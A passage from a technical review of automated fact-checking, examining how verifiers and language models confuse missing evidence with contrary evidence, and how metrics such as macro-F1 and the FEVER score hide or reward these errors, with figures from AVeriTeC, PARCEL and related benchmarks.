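A model's failure to return NEI can come from the program that turns its scores into verdicts rather than from its training. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested an NLI model that recognised only 47 of 1,025 NEI claims and labelled 531 refuted and 447 supported. The program compared only the entailment and contradiction scores, so retraining the model would not have fixed the problem. In one case, the program returned "supported" even though the model gave neutral 97% of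 the probability.

### Contrastive pairs

One way to block shortcuts is to show the model the same claim with two almost identical texts that call for different verdicts. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) does this with VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia edits. When an edit changed a fact, annotators wrote one claim that the old sentence supported and the new one refuted, and another with the verdicts reversed. For example, if an edit raised a car's reported sales from 4.7 to 5.3 million, the claim that it sold more than 5 million changes from refuted to supported. Where a direct contradiction was impossible, the annotators used the NEI label.

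Schuster and colleagues added artificial edits of FEVER's evidence, bringing the total to 488,904 claim-evidence pairs. An encoder trained on FEVER alone changed its verdict on only 56% of FEVER claims when the evidence changed to its opposite. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%, while accuracy on FEVER's ordinary examples fell from 95.1% to 94.2%.

This shows that contrastive training makes verdicts depend more on the evidence, but it bears only indirectly on NEI, because the artificial edits contain no NEI pairs and only about 14% of all pairs are NEI. Later users sometimes drop even these. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) keeps 5,227 VitaminC test pairs in which a changed number reverses the verdict, and discards every NEI example. Training on the remaining pairs could teach a model to notice when a number has changed, but not when it concerns something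 else.

### Drift towards neutral verdicts

Sometimes the untrained model answers NEI too often, and fine-tuning corrects this. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DebateCV, a system in which one language model argues for a claim, another argues against it from the same evidence, and a third, the moderator, gives the verdict. The paper tests the system on AVeriTeC with Llama-3.1-8B as the moderator.

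The untrained moderator tended to choose one of the two neutral labels even when the evidence was sufficient. With retrieved evidence, its false positive rate (the share of other claims that wrongly received the label) was 9.4% for "not enough evidence" and 26.2% for "conflicting evidence", compared with 4.5% and 12.6% for a single model without a debate. He and colleagues suggest that the moderator avoids contradicting either debater.

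They had the system debate 3,068 training claims. First they fine-tuned the moderator on debates it had judged correctly, then they trained it to prefer corrected verdicts over its own wrong ones. The false positive rates fell to 2.0% and 1.5%, and accuracy rose from 53.4% to 72.0%.

He and colleagues do not report how many NEI claims the trained moderator still recognised, and giving fewer NEI verdicts is an improvement only if the moderator still gives the correct ones. Another of their results is concerning. When the system received no evidence, the trained moderator's verdicts still matched the original labels for 65.0% of the claims, up from 46.0% before training. Few AVeriTeC claims are NEI, so most of those matches must be decisive verdicts given without evidence. Most AVeriTeC claims are refuted, so the moderator may simply have learned that "refuted" is usually right.

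Fine-tuned models can also drift towards NEI. Ortega and Gómez-Pérez (2025), in *SciClaims*, compared MultiVerS, a fine-tuned verifier, with a zero-shot Llama 3 model. MultiVerS had the higher F1 on SciFact (0.73 against 0.68), but on new claims that their system extracted from 120 biomedical documents, it gave a decisive verdict only 4% to 6% of the time, compared with 53% to 59% for Llama. Ortega and Gómez-Pérez count Llama's decisive verdicts as an advantage. But a larger model acting as judge rated the two verifiers' labels almost equally accurate (59% to 62% for MultiVerS, 63% to 66% for Llama), so it is unclear how many of Llama's extra verdicts were right.

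### A training recipe and its limits

These results suggest the following procedure for fine-tuning a verifier.

1. Test the model zero-shot on refuted claims and on NEI claims with near-miss evidence, and record the results separately. Without this baseline, it is impossible to tell what training has removed.
2. Read the evidence field of some examples with each label, exactly as the model will receive it. Empty fields and differences in length are easy to spot at this stage.
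3. Give most NEI claims near-miss or cited text, and have people check a sample. Keep some random passages and placeholders if the verifier will meet them in use.
4. Include claims that appear once with evidence that settles them and once with similar text that does not. Keep the two texts about the same length.
5. If examples from the target domain are scarce, train on a large dataset first and then on a small set from the target domain with equal numbers of each label.
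6. After training, repeat the tests from step 1 and compare how often the model gives each verdict with how often each label occurs.

The mixture in step 3 does not seem to need precise tuning. In the training set with all five types, only 110 of Qwen's 294 NEI examples had near-miss or cited evidence, and that was enough to prevent the collapse. DeBERTa also did best with all five types. It recognised 91.5% of the hard examples, compared with 77.0% after training on near-miss and cited evidence together and 17.8% after training on only the three easy types.

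Qiu and colleagues add a reporting checklist. A report should give the score for each type of NEI evidence, the worst of those scores, and the rates of false support and false refutation. It should state how the builders made each NEI example, whether surface features such as length differ between labels, and which hard examples people have checked. It should also describe the model and its training, since a model that looks robust zero-shot can lose that robustness after fine-tuning. At a minimum, they recommend one placeholder-like test as a control and one human-checked near-miss test to measure competence.

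The evidence for the recipe is narrow. Qiu and colleagues tested only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, both before and after fine-tuning, and they fine-tuned it only with LoRA. They excluded Llama-3.1-8B because its F1 for NEI changed by up to 0.22 when they reordered the labels in the prompt. Their check on FEVER used only simple models based on word counts, and nobody verified the missing-link examples from HoVer by hand.

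The hard set also has only 54 examples, so a recall of 0.856 has a margin of error of about 9 points. That is too wide to determine which of the two successful mixtures is better for Qwen, but the fall to 0.011 is far too large to be chance. The argument about the loss does not depend on a model's size, but it is unknown how much damage the same amount of placeholder training would do to a much larger model.

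## How to score a verifier so that the two errors stay visible

Researchers usually sum up a verifier's results in one number, such as accuracy or macro-F1. That number can be the same for a verifier that refutes claims without evidence and one that overlooks contrary evidence.

In a hypothetical test with 100 supported, 100 refuted and 100 NEI claims, verifier A labels 30 of the NEI claims "refuted" and verifier B labels 30 of the refuted claims NEI. Both label every other claim correctly.

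| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| Accuracy with refuted and NEI merged | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NEI claims called refuted (false refutations) | 30% | 0% |
| Refuted claims called NEI (missed refutations) | 0% | 30% |

A and B tie because swapping the labels "refuted" and "NEI" throughout A's results gives B's results. Any score that treats the labels alike must therefore be the same for both. A's F1 is 0.870 for refuted and 0.824 for NEI, and B's scores are the reverse, so their averages are equal.

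A benchmark that ranks verifiers by macro-F1, as *MiniVer-V* (2026) does for the checking of short videos, would therefore put A and B level.

Precision and recall for each label would distinguish A from B. *OpenFC* (2026), which trains a model to search for evidence and check claims against it, reports both alongside accuracy and macro-F1. But these figures don't always show which errors a verifier makes. Suppose verifier C calls 10 supported claims refuted, 10 refuted claims NEI and 10 NEI claims supported. Verifier D calls 10 supported claims NEI, 10 NEI claims refuted and 10 refuted claims supported. With 100 claims per label, C and D both have a precision and recall of 0.90 on every label, yet only D calls NEI claims refuted. Only the full table of labels against verdicts shows this difference.

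### Merging refuted and NEI

Many checks of generated text allow only two answers. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested two models on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes its answer from retrieved documents. Under the prompt, a model must answer "not supported" if any important part of the claim is "missing, only partially supported, contradicted, numerically wrong", or faulty in a few other ways. Because the same answer covers both missing and contradicted claims, A and B would both score 100% on this task.

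There is a good case for merging the labels. A summary should leave out any sentence its source doesn't support, whether the source contradicts it or never mentions it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, accept that support from the source is often the right target for summaries and RAG. Merging the labels also spares annotators the distinction they find hardest.

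An editor who has to act on a verdict of "not supported" can't tell from it whether to correct the sentence from the source or look for another source.

The merged label is also wrong for some purposes. Valjakka and colleagues studied benchmarks that compare a model's answer to a question with a short reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris, which lies on the Seine". The reference does not entail the part about the Seine, so a labeller that looks for support marks the answer as a hallucination, although everything in it is true. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then compared their labels with those of seven language models acting as judges. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement with people improved when the prompt asked about factual errors instead of missing support. (The people could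 look facts up elsewhere, so "factually wrong" in this study is broader than "refuted by the reference".)

A program can merge three labels into two after the verdict, but it cannot reverse the merge. *FaaF* (Katranidis and Barany, 2024) let models answer "true", "false" or "not clear from the given passage", and counted "not clear" as false. Even after this merging, the extra option made the larger models more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo's error rate fell from 22.4% to 17.7% on passages written without a source, and from 8.5% to 6.7% on deliberately incomplete ones. Claude 3 Opus improved by one or two points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo got worse. The gains were less consistent when the models also had to quote their evidence, and all these models are old. Still, asking for three labels takes little extra effort and keeps missing evidence distinguishable from contrary evidence.

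*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which checks papers written by AI against the originals, uses separate labels for "neutral" and "contradictory" claims. A second check re-examines each claim flagged as contradictory, which can remove false refutations. It cannot find missed refutations because it does not re-examine claims marked neutral.

### How class shares change the incentives

A and B tie because the test has equal numbers of each label. In AVeriTeC's development set, 61.0% of claims are refuted, 24.4% supported, 7.6% conflicting and 7.0% NEI. If A and B made the same errors at the same rates on that set, and no others, A would lose 2.1 points of accuracy (30% of 7.0) and B would lose 18.3 (30% of 61.0). Accuracy would therefore favour A, which refutes claims without evidence.

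The class ratio also affects each verdict, because a verifier maximises accuracy by choosing the most probable label. When refuted claims are 8.7 times as common as NEI claims, NEI is the better guess only if the text the verifier reads is more than 8.7 times as likely for an NEI claim as for a refuted one. When the two classes are equally common, the text only has to be more likely for an NEI claim than for a refuted one.

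*Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (Malon, 2024) describes the system that team Papelo entered in the 2024 AVeriTeC competition. GPT-4o searches the web, asks follow-up questions and then gives a verdict. On the first 200 development claims, the system's accuracy was 0.415 when it could choose among all four labels and 0.750 when Malon removed NEI and "conflicting". Nine other two-label versions scored between 0.700 and 0.745. Removing both labels can lower accuracy by at most 14.6 percentage points, the share of claims that carry them, and the four-label version was losing far more than that by using them too often.

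The two-label version would have scored higher than the four-label one on macro-F1. Averaging the F1 scores that Malon reports, with zeros for the two missing labels, gives 0.39 for the two-label version and 0.32 for the four-label one. The four-label model recognised so few NEI claims (its F1 for them was 0.148) that including the label added little to its score. Removing the NEI label was sensible for the competition, but the resulting system wrongly labels every NEI claim as refuted or supported.

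Papelo came fifth of 21 teams in the AVeriTeC competition. In *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) call ignoring the rare labels a common strategy. The competition's score counts a correct verdict only if the evidence is also adequate. The average score across all systems was 0.32 on refuted claims and 0.06 on NEI claims. The winner scored 0.73 on refuted claims and 0.12 on NEI claims. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a year later, with limits on model size and running time, no system scored above 0.1 on NEI or conflicting claims.

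The organisers also had members of the competing teams judge a sample of the retrieved evidence themselves. When these readers found the evidence insufficient, the systems had answered "refuted" 60.3% of the time and NEI 22.1%. When the readers found that the evidence refuted the claim, the systems had answered NEI only 4.9% of the time. The sample is small (the percentages imply 68 insufficient cases and 103 refuted ones), but the systems clearly mistook insufficient evidence for refutation far more often than the reverse, an error that the class shares would encourage.

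Other datasets are even more lopsided. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* that 92.8% of the development claims are refuted, compared with 78.1% of the test claims. A program that always answered "refuted" would therefore have almost 15 points lower label accuracy on the test set than on the development set.

### The FEVER score

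FEVER's main score, by contrast, favors verdicts of "not enough info" (NEI). A correct verdict of supported or refuted earns credit only if the system also returns at least one complete set of the reference evidence, while a correct NEI verdict needs no evidence.

Requiring evidence stops systems from earning credit for lucky guesses. NEI (not enough information) verdicts are exempt because no sentence in Wikipedia can show that the rest of Wikipedia contains no relevant evidence. But the exemption makes NEI the safe answer. Suppose a system thinks a claim is refuted with probability 0.6 and NEI with probability 0.4, and that if the claim is refuted, there is an even chance that the system has found a complete set of evidence. Answering "refuted" then earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 on average, while answering NEI earns 0.40, so the system scores better by giving the verdict it considers less likely.

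FEVER's test set has equal numbers of each label, so a program that always answers NEI scores 33.33%. In the competition that Thorne and colleagues ran, the 16th-place system scored 30.20% with an evidence recall of only 0.01%, so nearly all of its score must have come from NEI claims. It beat the organisers' baseline, which scored 27.45%, even though the baseline labelled more claims correctly (48.84% compared with 33.45%).

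A and B no longer tie under this score. If each finds complete evidence for half of the claims that it correctly labels supported or refuted, A scores 56.7% and B 61.7%. A refutation can also lose credit because the annotation is incomplete. Volunteers who reviewed claims after the competition found 308 new sets of evidence for claims already labelled supported or refuted. A system that relied on one of these sets could get no credit for it until the organisers added it.

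AVeriTeC and AVerImaTeC require adequate evidence for every verdict, including NEI. This stops NEI from being a safe default, but verifiers still have an incentive to favor the more common verdicts. Reporting verdict accuracy separately from evidence quality keeps these two problems apart.

### A minimum report

A report that keeps both errors visible contains at least

1. the full table of correct labels against verdicts, in counts;
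2. the rates of false refutation and false support, as shares of all NEI claims, and of missed refutation, as a share of all refuted claims;
3. the false refutation and false support rates for each type of NEI evidence;
4. an uncertainty interval for each rate;
5. the class shares in the test and the shares expected in use.

Benchmarks with three labels can supply the first two items without extra work. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), which tests models on legal claims, separately reports how often they wrongly accept refuted claims as supported and how often they do so for claims that the source doesn't mention. The second rate is more than three times the first. A single error rate for all unsupported claims would have hidden this difference.

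The third item, which is also on Qiu and colleagues' checklist, matters because the average false refutation rate depends on the mix of empty and near-miss evidence in the test. Suppose a verifier never refutes a claim whose evidence field is empty but refutes 40% of claims with near-miss evidence. Its false refutation rate is 20% on a test with equal numbers of both, and 4% on a test with nine empty fields for every near-miss.

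Confidence intervals matter most for rare labels. If a verifier makes no errors on n claims, the upper end of the usual exact 95% interval for its error rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For the 54 claims in Qiu and colleagues' hard set, that upper end is 6.6%. AVerImaTeC's development set has only about six NEI claims, so a verifier that refuted none of them could still have a false refutation rate as high as 46%. With the 35 NEI claims in AVeriTeC's development set, a measured rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would require about 320 NEI claims.

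Collecting that many NEI claims at AVeriTeC's class shares would mean labelling about 4,600 claims, so it makes sense to add extra NEI claims deliberately. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* does this for the NEI and conflicting labels and reports them separately. The extra claims don't bias the error rates within a label if they are typical of that label. They do change accuracy and precision, so the evaluator has to recalculate both for realistic class shares.

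An evaluator comparing two verifiers on the same claims should calculate an interval for the difference between them. Usmanova and colleagues count a difference as significant only if the two systems' separate 95% intervals do not overlap. This strict rule can miss real differences, as Do Rosario and Atef's results show. They gave the same 495 claims to GPT-6 Astra and to Jev, a much cheaper model that returns a label and a probability but no text. Averaged over 11 datasets, the two models' balanced accuracy (the mean of the recalls for the two labels) was almost the same, at 73.8% for Astra and 73.3% for Jev. But Jev approved 23.2% of the 198 unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra.

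Separate intervals for these two rates would overlap, running from about 17% to 29% and from about 9% to 19%. The interval for the difference runs from 4.6 to 13.6 points, which excludes zero. It is more sensitive because it compares Jev and Astra claim by claim. Jev alone approved 22 of the unsupported claims, and Astra alone approved 4. This split would be very unlikely if the two were equally likely to approve an unsupported claim. LLM-AggreFact, the source of the claims, has only two labels, so it is unknown how many of the wrongly approved claims the evidence contradicted.

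How far a reader can trust a verdict depends on how common each class is in use. In the test with equal classes, 100 of A's 130 "refuted" verdicts were right, a precision of 77%. Suppose A then meets 1,000 claims, of which 100 are supported, 100 refuted and 800 NEI. It still refutes 30% of the NEI claims, so it makes 240 false refutations and 100 correct ones, and its precision falls to 29%. B would correctly refute 70 of the 100 refuted claims, miss the other 30, and make no false refutations. Whether A's false refutations or B's misses are worse depends on what people do with the verdicts.

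A dataset's labels are a poor guide to these shares, because a claim that annotators settled becomes NEI when the retriever misses the evidence. About 9% of the claims in the 2024 AVeriTeC test were NEI, but readers found the systems' retrieved evidence insufficient in about 24% of cases, even after setting aside evidence that was empty, unintelligible or irrelevant. To estimate the shares for a working system, an evaluator has to label a random sample of its claims against the evidence its retriever returns.

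## Which errors current models make

In 2021, language models often confused missing evidence with contrary evidence, even on short passages. The best model that Gupta and colleagues tested most often mistook claims with not enough information (NEI) for refuted ones. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested six models, ranging from 44 million parameters to the 280 billion of DeepMind's Gopher. They ran FEVER with all three labels and again with only supported and refuted, taking the label a model rated most probable as its verdict. Fact-checking was one of the areas where size helped most.

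Those models were trained on at most 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time. Current models can read a whole court decision and follow written definitions of the labels, and they often reason before they answer. They still make all three errors, but which error is most common depends on the test.

### False support on invented legal claims

Lawyers often add a short explanation in brackets after citing a case, saying what the court held or why. *When Citations Mislead?* introduces PARCEL, a benchmark of claims written in this style. A language model generated 849 supported claims from 85 decisions issued in 2024 and 2025 by the New York State Court of Appeals, guided by examples from real legal briefs. From these it generated about 1,700 refuted claims and 849 "not found" claims (PARCEL's name for NEI), for a total of 3,396. Seven models, with no training on the task, received each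 claim with the full decision and a short instruction.

The table shows their verdicts, in per cent of the claims with each correct label.

| Correct label | Verdict: supported | Verdict: refuted | Verdict: not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not found | 15.4 | 5.4 | 79.2 |
| Refuted | 4.3 | 94.3 | 1.4 |
| Supported | 97.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

On average, false supports were almost three times as common as false refutations, and missed refutations were rare, but models differed widely. The last two columns of the next table are calculated from rounded figures in the paper, so they can be off by about half a point.

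| Model | Accuracy | False support | False refutation | Missed refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.7% | 1% | 1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 8.3% | 6% | 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 9.6% | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 12.6% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 11.7% | 7% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 13.4% | 2% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 48.8% | 6% | 2% |

Llama marked nearly half of the not-found claims as supported. Excluding Llama lowers the average false-support rate from 15.4% to 9.9% and leaves the false-refutation rate at about 5%. GLM-4.7 made slightly more false refutations than false supports. Its accuracy was similar to that of gpt-oss-120b, but gpt-oss-120b seldom refuted a claim without evidence and missed more real refutations than any other model.

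The type of change made to the claim also matters. This table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Change to the claim | Correct label | Average of seven models | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a name with another from the decision | Refuted | 91 | 98 | 81 |
| Reverses the outcome | Refuted | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| Alters a condition | Refuted | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| Attributes the majority's view to a dissent, or the reverse | Refuted | 87 | 86 | 93 |
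| Adds a precedent that the decision does not cite | Not found | 74 | 95 | 24 |
| Adds a plausible detail that the decision omits | Not found | 83 | 96 | 45 |
| Says the court declined to address an argument that never came up | Not found | 82 | 93 | 72 |

(The averages come from the models' individual scores. The paper prints figures one or two points lower for the last four rows.)

The paper names uncited precedents as the hardest type, but this is mostly due to Llama's low score on them. The other six models average about 83% on uncited precedents, close to their 84% on arguments that never came up and 86% on swaps between majority and dissent. Those swaps are the hardest refuted claims because the words of the claim do appear in the decision, and the model has to work out which judge wrote them.

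### Disputed labels and a possible home advantage

Some of PARCEL's labels are open to dispute. For example, if the claim is that a court relied on a certain precedent and the decision never mentions it, PARCEL labels the claim "not found". But a decision is a complete record of the cases it cites, so under the rule for complete sources, the absence refutes the claim. A model that answers "refuted" is arguably correct, but PARCEL counts its answer as a false refutation. This argument doesn't apply to details that a court can leave out, such as the date of a motion.

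Other disputes concern background knowledge. In one example, a court decision upholds a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The claim says the case involved leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured, which is what that section covers. PARCEL labels the claim "not found" because the decision gives only the section number, but models often answered "supported". The paper attributes this to memorised legal knowledge overriding the text, which is probably what happened. Whether the answer is an error depends on what a verifier may add to the evidence, and many lawyers would allow the wording of a statute that the decision cites.

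Gemini 3 Flash, the top scorer, may also have written the claims. The paper says that Gemini extracted the examples from the briefs, but attributes the claims only to "the model". It describes people inspecting those examples and the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong, but no human check of the full set of labels. If Gemini did write the claims, a detail counts as "not found" because Gemini judged it absent from the decision, and it would tend to make the same judgement when tested.

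The results only partly support this suspicion. Gemini 3 Flash has its largest lead on the not-found claims, where it scored 95% and the next best model scored 86%. But four of the other six models beat it on swaps between majority and dissent. Gemini's 97% score is therefore weaker evidence than the 95% score of Kimi K2 Thinking, which had no such connection to the benchmark.

The paper suggests that having several models vote could reduce errors, since there were only eight claims that all seven got wrong, but the gain may be small. At least four models failed on 158 claims (4.65%), so a majority vote is guaranteed to be right on about 95% of the claims, which is no better than the best single models. Voting would help more if a user had only the weaker models.

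### False refutation on claims from fact-checkers

The balance between the two errors changes on claims that people have actually made. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which seven teams checked 1,000 such claims. Each system searched a fixed collection of web pages for evidence. It had to run on a single graphics processor, use only models with public weights and average at most a minute per claim.

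Members of six teams and two volunteers then read a sample of the retrieved evidence and gave their own verdicts. The percentages imply that they found the evidence insufficient in 37 cases. In those cases the systems had answered

- "refuted" 40.5% of the time,
- "supported" 29.7%,
- NEI 24.3%, and
- "conflicting evidence" 5.4%.

When the readers thought that the evidence refuted the claim, the systems had answered "not enough information" (NEI) only 5.9% of the time. So missed refutations were rare, as in PARCEL, but false refutations outnumbered false supports.

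In the previous year's competition, systems answered "refuted" in 60.3% of the 68 cases with insufficient evidence. The drop to 40.5% of 37 cases the following year could be due to chance, because both samples are small. The share of cases that systems correctly recognised as insufficient changed little, from 22.1% to 24.3%.

These figures are especially useful because the readers judged the text that the systems had used, so systems were not penalized for finding evidence that differed from the annotators'.

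Refuted claims made up 71.9% of the test set and NEI claims 4.2%. As in the previous year, this imbalance gave an advantage to systems that favoured "refuted", and some teams left out the rare labels. One team kept them, but to save time its system assigned NEI and "conflicting evidence" based only on text similarity, without using the language model, and it scored zero on both labels.

Models can lean towards refutation even without such an incentive. In the CROWN-QA tests, they often answered "no" when a missing item left the question open.

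### Missed refutations on scientific claims

Small models reading scientific text miss refutations more often. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning failed to identify about 62% of SciFact's refuted claims.

Usmanova and colleagues report F1 by label on SciFact for several set-ups. The table compares two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 with AIC CTU, which won the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, and SANCTUARY, which also took part. Both competition systems used language models of about 14 billion parameters.

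| Set-up | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, retrieved evidence | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Llama 70B, claim only | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Llama 70B, retrieved evidence | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| AIC CTU | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| SANCTUARY | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Systems differ in which label they handle worst. For AIC CTU it is NEI by a wide margin, while for both Llama models with retrieved evidence it is "refuted". SANCTUARY handles all three labels about equally well. Usmanova and colleagues also inspected individual errors and found that language models answered NEI too often on scientific and informal text, and "refuted" too often on AVeriTeC.

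Many unnecessary NEI verdicts occur because the search misses evidence. A keyword search can miss the decisive sentence if, for example, the claim is that a drug "inhibits" tumour growth but the abstract uses "suppresses". The verifier is then right to return NEI for the text it received, even though the verdict doesn't match the benchmark's label.

### Claude Opus 4.8 with poor evidence

The same ambiguity affects the most striking result in the study. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, 63 AVeriTeC claims with the same prompt and three kinds of evidence:

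| Evidence | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 of 63 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| Retrieved by keyword search | 24 of 63 | 38.1% | 36.6% |
| Reference evidence | 55 of 63 | 87.3% | 71.2% |

In a test by Usmanova and colleagues, a model gave fewer than half as many correct verdicts with retrieved evidence as with no evidence. They conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck, because the model and prompt stayed the same. But they don't break the results down by label, so it is unknown which verdicts replaced the correct ones.

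The keyword search found only about 13% of the reference evidence on AVeriTeC, so the passages would often not have settled the claim. If Opus switched to NEI, it may have been right to do so. If it instead took the passages as proof for or against the claim, it made real errors, possibly many false refutations.

When Llama 70B received retrieved evidence on SciFact, its F1 rose from 0.13 to 0.53 for NEI and fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for supported. Both changes are consistent with the model switching to NEI more often.

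Another experiment with Opus suggests the opposite. In this version, the model could request a second search instead of giving a verdict, but it did so for only 16 of the 63 claims. Only 30 final verdicts were correct, so at least 17 of the 47 immediate verdicts were wrong by the benchmark's labels. A model that found most of the evidence insufficient should have requested a second search more often, although some of the immediate verdicts could themselves have been NEI.

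On 55 claims from ClimateCheck, accuracy was 69.1% without evidence, 60.0% with retrieved evidence and 70.9% with reference evidence. With samples this small, the 9-point fall with retrieved evidence could be chance, but the 43-point fall on AVeriTeC is too large to be. To find out what caused the larger fall, someone would have to label the retrieved passages by hand and compare those labels with the model's verdicts.

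### Low scores that hide the direction of error

Competition results often include a separate score for NEI claims. These scores are strikingly low, but they don't show what the systems answered instead.

In the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, the seven teams averaged 0.03 on NEI claims and 0.02 on conflicting ones. The winner had the highest NEI score, 0.10, or about 4 of the 42 claims, and four teams scored zero. Scores for the common labels were also low, averaging 0.28 for refuted and 0.22 for supported, because a correct verdict counted only if the system had retrieved more than half of the facts in the reference evidence.

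Cao and colleagues found much the same in the AVerImaTeC competition, where claims combine text with images. They describe the scores on NEI and conflicting claims as close to zero. Here are the systems built on the most capable models, together with the organisers' baseline:

| System | Language model | Refuted | NEI | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE (winner) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
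| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The baseline came last overall but first on NEI, perhaps only because it answered NEI more readily. The test set has about 21 NEI claims and 7 conflicting ones, so the baseline's NEI score of 0.19 represents 4 claims, and the winner's score of 0.29 on conflicting evidence represents 2. These counts are too small to rank the systems on either label, but they do show that a strong language model doesn't by itself produce a good NEI score in this kind of test.

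Political claims pose a different problem, because the fact-checkers' verdicts include no "not enough information" (NEI) label. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", for ridiculous falsehoods. The models could also answer NEI. In one condition, they received summaries of PolitiFact articles retrieved for their similarity to the claim.

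DeVerna and colleagues scored the NEI answers by counting information as missing whenever the search failed to return the article about the claim being checked. This happened for about 3% of claims. By this measure, all the models had low precision and recall on NEI.

The low precision is partly due to how rarely articles are missing. If 3% of claims lack their article and a model answers NEI for 10% of all claims, its precision cannot exceed 30%, even if it identifies every missing article. The low recall is more worrying, since the prompt included an instruction to answer NEI when the summaries were irrelevant. But a summary about a similar claim can be enough for a verdict, and a decisive answer is then correct.

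Models also seem to have responded to failed searches. They answered NEI nearly twice as often for "Pants on Fire" claims, for which the search failed more often. The study shows that models seldom decline to give a verdict, but it provides little evidence about whether they lean towards support or refutation when they should decline.

### Why the results disagree

NEI recall is 79% in PARCEL, while the NEI score in AVeriTeC is 0.03. Several differences between the tests contribute to this large gap, and some of their effects can be estimated.

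Class shares explain only a little of the low F1 for "not enough information" (NEI) on real claims. With PARCEL's average error rates, F1 for NEI is about 0.87. In AVeriTeC's 2025 mix, 719 of every 1,000 claims are refuted and 42 are NEI. At the same error rates, the models would correctly identify about 33 of those NEI claims and wrongly label about 10 refuted claims as NEI, so F1 would fall to 0.78. That is still far above any result on real claims. Class shares do more harm when developers tune a system to them or remove the rare labels.

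The evidence requirement matters more, but it isn't the whole explanation either. When Usmanova and colleagues scored AIC CTU and SANCTUARY on AVeriTeC verdicts alone, without checking whether the evidence matched, F1 for NEI was still only 0.21 and 0.19, compared with 0.76 and 0.83 for refuted. The requirement may also be unusually hard to meet for NEI claims, because their reference evidence can include questions to which the annotators found no answer, and a system can retrieve little that would match a missing answer.

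A larger difference is in the evidence. In PARCEL, each model reads the complete, well-organised document that the claim is about, whereas the systems in AVeriTeC work with fragments of web pages, many of them only nearly relevant. A fragment about the right person but the wrong year is easy to mistake for a contradiction. People also read and judged the systems' evidence, which allows a comparison without the evidence requirement. By their judgement, the systems recognised insufficient evidence 24% of the time, compared with 79% in PARCEL. Part of that gap must come from the models, since the competition's limits ruled out the largest ones.

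Differences between the claims in PARCEL and AVeriTeC may explain why the direction of error changes between them. PARCEL's not-found claims are plausible additions to a real decision, and some of them are true. AVeriTeC's claims come from fact-checkers, who mostly investigate claims they suspect are false. If a model judges a claim by how likely it sounds when the evidence doesn't settle it, it will wrongly label such claims as supported in PARCEL and as refuted in AVeriTeC.

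In a study by Usmanova and colleagues, Llama 70B answered "refuted" for more than 85% of the claims in ClimateFEVER, a set of climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia, although fewer than 20% have that label. The model must have given these answers in the run without evidence, because its accuracy in the run with evidence was too high for it to have answered "refuted" so often. The subject alone seems to have led the model to treat most claims as false.

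Label noise makes all these comparisons less certain. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models classify 40 errors from their four datasets. Both models judged 38% of them to be annotation mistakes or debatable cases, often on the border between refuted and NEI. The true share could be quite different, because the classifiers were themselves language models, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55), and the sample was small. Usmanova and colleagues therefore treat differences of less than about 5 points as too small to interpret. By that standard, Gemini 3 Flash's 2-point lead over Kimi K2 Thinking in PARCEL would mean little. Llama's 49% rate of false support is far too high for label noise to explain.

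## What happens when the evidence is taken away

A model can reach the correct verdict on a supported or refuted claim without using the evidence, because it may already know the answer or guess it from the claim's wording. The most direct check is to delete the text that settles the claim and ask again. If the model relied on that text, its verdict should change to NEI.

### Deleting a phrase or a sentence

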